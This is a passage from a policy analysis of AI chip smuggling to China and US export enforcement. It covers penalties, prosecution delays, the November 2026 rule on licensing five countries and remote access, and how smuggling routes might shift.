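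Even an unreliable test helps when most of the machines are fake. If every server in a building is a dummy and an inspector has a 10 percent chance of spotting each one, 20 independent checks have an 88 percent chance of exposing the fraud. A much better test is to switch on the sampled machines, read each chip's identity electronically and give it a short job to run. Recording the identities would also stop an owner from showing the same chips at two sites.

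BIS could randomly sample sites as well as chips. It now picks buyers that look suspicious, which makes sense for catching smugglers but is little help in measuring how common smuggling is. If officers visited 100 randomly chosen buyers and found gaps at ten of them, the true share with gaps would probably be between 5 and 18 percent. Diversion could be estimated much more reliably from these visits than from Epoch AI's comparison with tax evasion, although they would miss buyers who fooled the inspectors.

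### From shipment to charges

Public US cases have taken between several months and almost four years from shipment to charges or a plea. The longest delay is in the case of Greg Lui, owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, and he has not been convicted.

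| Case | Purchases or shipments | Charges or plea | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty plea, October 2025 | 5 to 12 months |
| Supermicro | April to May 2025 (shipments that prosecutors quantified) | Charges, March 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 to January 2025 | Charges, by February 2026 | Up to 16 months |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | October 2023 (order that failed) | Charges, March 2026 | 29 months |
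| Lui | 2023 to 2024 | Charges, October 2026 | 21 to 45 months |

These figures probably understate the usual delay, because the table can't include shipments from 2024 or 2025 that prosecutors have yet to charge. The lawyer David Rybicki told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop. The inspector general says a BIS case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus that it opened in the audit period.

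Chips last longer than most of these delays. After two years, about 84 percent of a shipment would still be running at an attrition rate of 9 percent a year, and 94 percent at a rate of 3 percent. Even at the higher rate, about two-thirds would still be running after four and a half years. The first years are also the most valuable. An H100 rented continuously at $2.10 an hour brings in about $37,000 in two years, before costs, more than the $25,000 it typically cost in the smuggling cases.

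David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, supports extending the statute of limitations for export violations from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. This would help prosecutors pursue schemes they discover late, but it would not reduce how long the buyer uses the chips.

A conviction rarely brings smuggled chips back. American agents could seize Hao Global's chips in a New Jersey warehouse, but a US court can't enforce a seizure order at a data center in Shenzhen.

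### Expected penalty and expected profit

A smuggler who cares only about money will compare the profit from a deal with the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty under export law at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Twice the value is higher for any sale above about $187,000, and a single eight-chip server costs more than that.

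The table assumes that the smuggler buys an H100 for $25,000, sells it as part of a large order, and keeps the profit even if caught. The highest resale price is the $50,000 that one Chinese broker reportedly charged. The last column gives the chance of punishment above which the deal loses money.

| Resale price | Profit per chip | Maximum civil penalty per chip | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
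| $27,500 | $2,500 | $55,000 | 4.5% |
| $35,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | 14% |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% |

The real chance of punishment is hard to know. Alan Hao Hsu's plea covers less than half a percent of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. If the courts eventually punished somebody for every chip that Company-1 bought, the share would rise to almost 18 percent. That would deter a smuggler with a thin margin, but not one who can resell chips at double the price.

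Many smugglers also can't or won't pay fines. A front company that passes its money on within days may have very little left when a court fines it. Peters argues that the civil maximum is too low to deter, and points out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. That limit would raise the maximum for an AI server from roughly $400,000 to $1.2 million, but for a $50 million order treated as one violation, it would be far below the $100 million allowed now. A higher cap would mostly affect companies with assets to lose. Smugglers would respond more to a higher chance of prison or of losing the goods.

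Prison is the main threat to people who live in the United States. The Lui charges carry a sentence of up to 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Chip cases so far offer little guide to actual sentences. EconoTimes mentions judgments in the five US cases it reviewed but not the sentences, and the court will not sentence Ting-Wei Sun until September 2027.

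BIS publishes totals for all its criminal cases. In fiscal year 2025, its investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment, an average of 41 months per conviction. If a smuggler had a 10 percent chance of conviction, the expected sentence would be about four months, while the profit could be millions of dollars. The average is only a rough guide to sentences for chip smuggling, because the total includes gun smugglers and a defendant sentenced to 192 months for offenses that included drug trafficking. The expected sentence is close to zero for someone who never leaves China.

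The same cases brought in $84 million in criminal fines, $82 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. BIS also imposed $108 million in civil penalties that year. The total, about $279 million, is more than three times the $87 million that Peters says his unit received. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers diverted 280,000 chips in 2025, which would be worth $7 billion at $25,000 each. Even if all the penalties had come from chip smuggling, they would have equaled about 4 percent of that value.

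Most of the civil penalty money came from cases other than chip smuggling. Cadence Design Systems, which sells software for designing chips, accounts for $95 million of the $108 million. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-factory equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the shipments' value, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Kessler told Congress that civil penalties in 2026 had already doubled the 2025 total, and this settlement alone is enough to explain the increase.

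These cases show that BIS can impose large penalties on established companies that keep records, have American assets and want to stay in business. They are weak evidence that BIS can deter a shell company, but they may encourage server makers to check their customers more carefully.

### Warning signs and whistleblowers

Sellers must not break export rules, but their duty to investigate buyers is much less clearly defined. Carelessness alone is not a crime, though BIS can impose civil penalties for some failures of supervision. For example, it fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a foreign country to companies on the Entity List.

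Much of the advice specific to AI chips is not binding. In May 2025 BIS published advice to industry on preventing diversion, which its annual report lists as guidance rather than a formal rule. A formal rule from January 2025 does add due-diligence requirements for advanced chips, but it mainly concerns the factories that make them. In a July 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a Politico report that the department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

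Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies Company-1, the buyer, as OBON, a Bangkok company. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center space its servers would need, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers. Nvidia answered that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "not a 'red flag' to be feared". Young companies do sometimes buy servers before their buildings are ready, but a seller could ask for a lease, a power contract and a completion date, then confirm them with the landlord and the utility. Requiring these checks above a certain order size would cost little compared with a shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It would have made the allegedly false leases in the Supermicro case riskier to use, though perhaps not impossible.

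Insiders can notice smuggling that inspectors miss. Grunewald and Fist propose a whistleblower program modeled on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The SEC program has paid more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of at least $7 billion. Under the same terms, a warehouse manager whose report of a smuggling scheme led to a $100 million penalty could receive $10 million to $30 million. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for such a program in April 2025.

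Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to allow qui tam lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. Neither measure was law when they wrote in June 2025.

Both would work best against companies with money. An informant promised 30 percent of a fine gets nothing if a bankrupt front company never pays it, so the program might need to pay a minimum reward or a share of the value of any chips that agents seize. A reward based on seizures would also encourage people to call while the chips are still in the warehouse, as the informant in the Hao Global case did without such a reward.

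### Disruption and replacement

Prosecutions probably do the most damage when they remove somebody who is hard to replace. A senior executive who can get a compliance hold lifted matters far more to a network than another company with a rented address. Most of the alleged diversion involves Supermicro or Megaspeed, so the market may depend heavily on a few large suppliers. If so, breaking up one of them could substantially reduce the flow of smuggled chips for months. Sun's agreement to testify could also expose other people. EconoTimes reports that two Taiwanese bank accounts are frozen in his case.

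Replacing the smaller participants seems easy. In March 2024, after orders allegedly placed by Tommy Shad English had begun to fail, his partner Matthew Kelly allegedly drafted a message seeking new collaborators and calling the business "lucrative". Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors semiconductor supply chains, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. A network that loses one shipment can afford to set up several new companies.

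New intermediaries may also look more legitimate. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Some of those deals may have been lawful, so the finding does not prove smuggling. But a buyer with a US address can get chips without an export license and then offer them to customers Nvidia has never screened.

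The evidence on the total flow weakly supports replacement. Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while BIS's indictments for all kinds of exports rose from 112 to 162. The big chip cases became public only late in that period or after it, so the figures can't show how smugglers reacted to them. The 2026 trade data that SemiAnalysis collected suggest large shipments continued after the Supermicro indictment in March. Prosecutors say Lui's alleged conspiracy lasted until at least mid-August, apparently of 2026, five months after that indictment.

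Resale prices would be a better test. If arrests restrict supply, the gap between H100 prices in Shenzhen and Singapore should widen after a large network collapses and stay wide until another replaces it. A wider gap would also raise the profit on the next shipment, so prosecutors would need to keep catching the replacements.

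## Licensing third countries and limiting remote access

Prosecutors usually learn of a shipment after the chips have gone. Under a license requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must approve the sale before the chips leave. Until November 2026, most companies in Southeast Asia could buy advanced chips without that approval. Chinese companies could also rent chips there, which gave them computing power without smuggling.

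BIS tried to close both routes with one rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments until January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so BIS apparently did not write the rule it has to enforce. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

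### The five countries and the United Arab Emirates

Sending advanced AI chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, as does transferring them within one of those countries. BIS decides case by case and, according to the National Law Review, will consider US security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

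Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in the smuggling cases. Brazil is harder to explain from the public record because none of the major US prosecutions involves it.

The main change for a smuggler with a front company in Bangkok is that an official now reads the false declaration. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 could order $2.5 billion in servers without any government reviewing its plans. Under the new rule, BIS could ask to see the company's lease and power contract before approving the first thousand servers, and could require an inspection before granting the next license. Forged leases might still get through, particularly if BIS has too few people to check them.

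The rule also makes prosecution easier. An unlicensed shipment to a Malaysian company is now a violation in itself, so the government no longer has to prove that anyone planned to send the chips on to China. However, smugglers who label GPUs as "adapters" would not apply for a license anyway.

Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States. Amazon, for example, can still equip a data center in Singapore without the license this part of the rule requires, provided its supplier reports each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the next month. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

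These reports will give BIS a partial record of new chips in the five countries, and an unknown American firm that suddenly buys 5,000 GPUs for a site in Johor should stand out. But the National Law Review's list of what the reports must contain doesn't include serial numbers, so an inspector would need the manufacturer's records to tell whether the machines on site are the ones in the report. The exception also depends on nationality, which is a weak test of honesty, since Hao Global was a Texas company.

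In July 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies could now receive AI chips without a license. The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, along with Amazon, Apple, xAI and other American companies operating there. Holland & Knight says the November rule requires a license for chips going to the Emirates unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities.

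A front company can get around a headquarters test more easily than a list of named companies, because BIS can vet each company before listing it. The choice of country looks more political. Freifeld reports that the reasons for the July change were the Emirates' help against Iran, trade with the United States and investments there. None of these shows that chips are less likely to leak from Abu Dhabi than from Kuala Lumpur.

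### The 12 million TPP threshold

The remote-access control applies in every foreign country. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries anywhere. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold:

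| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have let a customer buy more than twice this amount in a year without a license. As chips get faster, it will take fewer of them to exceed the threshold, and four of the newest racks are already enough.

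A Chinese company could still rent 757 H100s from a foreign data center without triggering this control. That much computing power is useful for research or for running a model, but small for training. A cluster of 757 H100s would need more than three years to do the work that Meta's 16,384 H100s did in 54 days of training Llama 3.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much hardware a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under it, while one that rents 800 for a day appears to exceed it despite doing far less computing.

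The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers" to stop operators from splitting a big customer among several sites. Linked data centers are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so two buildings in different cities can count as one.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not make clear whose use must be added together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Together they use about 15.8 million TPP, over the threshold, but each uses less than 1.6 million. A cautious operator will add them up. Whether use is combined matters a great deal to a cloud company with many small Chinese customers.

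A large Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. This would work poorly for training one model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but much better for running a finished model, because each site can answer its own users. If the company's software spread requests among the ten sites, BIS might argue that they were linked, but the operators might not know about one another. The threshold therefore probably restricts training models more than running them.

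### Checking the customer's customer

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a chip supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. The supplier has to find out how the data center screens its customers, including whether companies or people in the restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data center can't or won't answer, a supplier that ships without resolving the doubt is presumed to know about a prohibited use.

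The checks also cover the clients of the company that signs the rental contract. If a Singaporean startup rents 1,000 H100s and uses them to train models for a firm in Hangzhou, or to provide finished models to a Chinese company, the data center may need a license even though its direct customer is not Chinese. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite contracts so they can ask customers what they do for others.

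A supplier still has to rely on documents from its prospective customer, the same weakness that front companies exploit in ordinary smuggling. But remote use leaves better evidence. A smuggler's contact with the seller can end when the chips leave the warehouse, while a renter has to log in and pay for as long as it uses the chips. An honest operator can watch that activity for changes, and an investigator with access to the billing records can review years of it.

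One exemption will be particularly hard to check. The exporter needs no license if the data center serves the restricted companies only with "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video in an app, and the exporter reports this to BIS. The definition excludes anything that generates new content. But the same GPU can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another, and neither a report nor a site visit would show the difference. An auditor would need detailed logs of the jobs that the chips ran.

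### How an installed chip can come to need a license

Suppose a data center in Johor lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents them to Malaysian banks and a Japanese game studio. In March 2027 the studio leaves, and a Chinese online retailer rents 800 of the chips the studio had used to train a language model. Nobody has sold or moved any hardware, but 800 H100s provide about 12.7 million TPP, and BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. The operator therefore needs a license before the retailer starts work.

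This control applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that bought them second-hand and had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a license must now warn recipients about it. The operator might cross the threshold without changing customers, for example if a Chinese company bought the Japanese studio and became its ultimate parent. WilmerHale notes that the control has no exception for American operators, so an American cloud company that needs no license to bring chips into Singapore may still need one to rent them out.

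Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The scope of this duty is unclear because it covers a "significant volume" of computing power without defining the phrase, although BIS seems to mean 12 million TPP.

Some operators may hesitate to apply. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already required a license to export chips on behalf of a Chinese company, including a company that would remotely use more than half of a data center's computing power. That test has no minimum size, so it could cover a data center with 100 H100s if a Chinese customer planned to use 60 of them. BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. An operator that asks for permission to keep serving a large Chinese customer may therefore be giving BIS evidence that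 its earlier business was illegal.

Lawyers dispute BIS's account of the 2023 rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats them as a retroactive ban. BIS issued guidance in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside the export rules and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As late as June 2026, BIS said that, "until further notice", its new guidance did not require genuine data-center operators to stop using installed chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

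The legal basis for the new control is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports everything in the rule. If a court agreed, the five-country requirement would probably survive, because it concerns shipments and transfers of hardware, but BIS might lose much of its power over chips that stay where they are.

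### Which operators have reason to comply

BIS can't switch off a data center in Johor. Its strongest threat is that, under the rule, existing providers without a license may "face future export restrictions". How much this threat matters depends on whether the operator wants more American chips.

Suppose an operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company at $2.10 an hour each, or about $18.4 million a year. If it could rent them to another customer for 20 percent less, obeying the rule would cost it $3.7 million a year. If it also expects $100 million in profit from future Nvidia servers, even a 4 percent chance of losing that supply would outweigh a year of the extra rent.

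An operator that has no plans to expand would lose nothing from a cutoff. If it built its data center for Chinese customers and has no others, it would have to give up most of the $18.4 million to comply with the rule. Such an operator could profit from ignoring the rule until its chips wear out.

Washington has other ways to put pressure on such a company. Nvidia could withdraw support, the host government could intervene, and banks might refuse to lend. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns companies that finance foreign data centers that the rule may affect them too. These threats have some force over a business with debts and a public address, but almost none over someone in Shenzhen with a room full of smuggled H100s.

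### What Chinese companies can use instead

A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips still wants computing power, and it can rent elsewhere, buy licensed chips, use Chinese chips or buy smuggled ones. The rule's effect on smuggling depends on how many companies choose each option.

ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that China uses around 2.7 million H100e and rents two-fifths of them, or about 1.1 million. If the rule removed a quarter of this rented capacity and every affected company replaced it with smuggled chips, demand for smuggled chips would rise by about 270,000 H100e. That is more than half of the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025.

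That is an extreme case, because many of these companies would get licenses, rent smaller amounts or delay their projects. Buying smuggled chips also requires a building, electricity and maintenance engineers, none of which a renter needs. But a stricter rule on renting seems likely to give companies more reason to smuggle. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* observes that they had little reason to divert chips into China when they could apparently use the same chips lawfully through a nearby data center.

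Some Chinese companies could rent chips in the United States. The control covers foreign data centers, so as written it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia. The United States may be the least harmful place for them to rent, because American investigators can get a warrant or subpoena there, and the chips would have to leave the country before anyone could divert them.

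Licensed purchases could reduce demand for smuggled chips much more, if the chips were delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times. If most of these were H200s, which do as much arithmetic as H100s, their total computing power would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

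Even after a sale is approved, the customer has to place an order, an American laboratory has to test the shipment, and Beijing has to let it in. Deliveries have lagged far behind approvals, and exports were still minimal in July. At $25,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia made in the quarter to October, before it stopped shipping, would be about 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number approved. The share is lower if H200s cost more. Including the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would raise the export total considerably, but customers on the mainland cannot use those chips.

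If licensed H200s were easy to get, they would limit what smugglers could charge. Nobody would pay a broker $50,000 for an H100 if they could buy an H200, with faster memory and a warranty, for, say, $35,000. For a smuggler who pays $25,000 per chip, that would cut the profit on each one from $25,000 to $10,000, so a smaller risk of punishment would be enough to deter them.

Licensing would do little about buyers whose military ties would disqualify them, and it might even concentrate smuggling on Blackwells. Licenses also can't undercut smugglers while Beijing blocks imports of the chips.

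The two governments' rules can also conflict. Chinese import licenses reportedly required buyers to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. A buyer that puts 1,000 of them in Malaysia and uses them from Beijing now needs a license for Malaysia and may need another for remote access. Storing the chips in Hong Kong avoids the need for the license for Malaysia but leaves them unused.

Chinese-made chips are the only substitute that can be sold without American permission. They compete most directly with smuggled chips in running models, because a company can adapt its software once and then use it for months. Training a large model is more demanding, and developers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia chips would have to rewrite some of it. Chinese buyers paid premiums for smuggled Nvidia chips in 2025, which suggests that domestic chips were too scarce or not good enough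 for many buyers.

The November rule is also meant to keep Chinese designers from getting better chips made abroad. It removes two ways for foreign factories to show that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer is not a controlled data-center chip. The designer now generally needs US approval or authorization. This should push more production into China's own factories. The change could raise demand for smuggled Nvidia chips while those factories' output is limited, but that demand should fall if the factories improve.

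### Responses from governments and industry

In July 2025, before the new license requirement, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, with at least 30 days' notice. The rule applies when a chip leaves Malaysia for China, the stage at which US officials have the least power. A smuggler can lie to Malaysian customs as easily as to American customs, but doing so now breaks a Malaysian rule specific to AI chips, and local police can investigate without waiting for the US government.

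Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two could show more than either figure alone. At the power use reported in the Supermicro case, 10,000 H100s need about 12.5 megawatts. If a site reported importing that many but drew 4 megawatts month after month, most of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else, and inspectors would know to visit that site. The power figures would not show who was renting the chips, so they would help more against smuggling than with the remote-access control.

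Singapore has relied more on fraud prosecutions, as in its Nvidia-linked server case. The rule gives all five governments a reason to improve their controls at home, since doing so should make licenses easier to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status under US export controls. These incentives and penalties may produce cooperation, but a government that has spent years attracting data centers has reasons to do only as much as Washington insists on.

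Beijing's most consequential response to US licensing has been to restrict imports itself. It held back H20s after Washington allowed them again in 2025, and later did the same with H200s. This favors Chinese chipmakers and gives Beijing some say over how much its companies depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. US officials therefore can't reduce smuggling just by approving more sales, because a Chinese company that can't get Beijing's permission to import Nvidia chips has the same reason to buy from a broker as one that can't get a US license.

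Nvidia has gone beyond what the rule requires in some respects, by imposing a tracking requirement on foreign neoclouds and reportedly halting server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Law firms have mostly warned clients about the cost of customer checks and the rule's undefined terms. They sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in making the rule sound difficult, but several of the ambiguities are plainly in the text. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues for companies to raise with BIS before the comment period closes.

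### Whether the routes will move

Now that shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a license, a broker can set up a company in another country. The Indian route that C4ADS found, for example, is outside the five listed countries. The Vietnamese route is too, but Vietnam has long been in one of several existing country groups for which the rule restores license requirements. More destinations therefore need a license than the five listed.

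A smuggling network that moves to another country needs a new front company, a warehouse, a freight agent who asks no questions and a plausible reason for a large order. A purchase of 10,000 GPUs attracts less attention in Johor, which has many data centers, than it would in a country with almost none. Networks can reroute small shipments more easily, since a courier with a few dozen circuit boards doesn't need a data-center industry for cover.

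The reduction in smuggling can be written as:

reduction = s × b × (1 − m)

Here s is the share of smuggled chips that passed through the five countries, b is the share of those chips that licensing blocks, and m is the share of the blocked chips that smugglers reroute. Nobody has measured any of these shares. If s were 80 percent, b were 50 percent and m were 60 percent, smuggling would fall by 16 percent. At the rate estimated for 2025, that would keep about 77,000 H100e a year out of China. If smugglers rerouted only 20 percent of the blocked chips, the reduction would double to 32 percent.

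BIS can lower m by quickly adding countries to the license requirement. It could look for sudden jumps in server imports, like the earlier ones in Southeast Asia, and designate a country before a new route becomes established. Each addition would burden more honest buyers and give BIS more applications to review. A worldwide license requirement would leave smugglers no license-free country to move to. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed such a requirement, but the administration abandoned it after industry and allied governments protested.

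Chinese renters have less to gain by moving to another country, because the remote-access control applies in India or Japan as it does in Malaysia. They are more likely to look for an operator that doesn't ask who its customers are, or one that already has all the American chips it wants.
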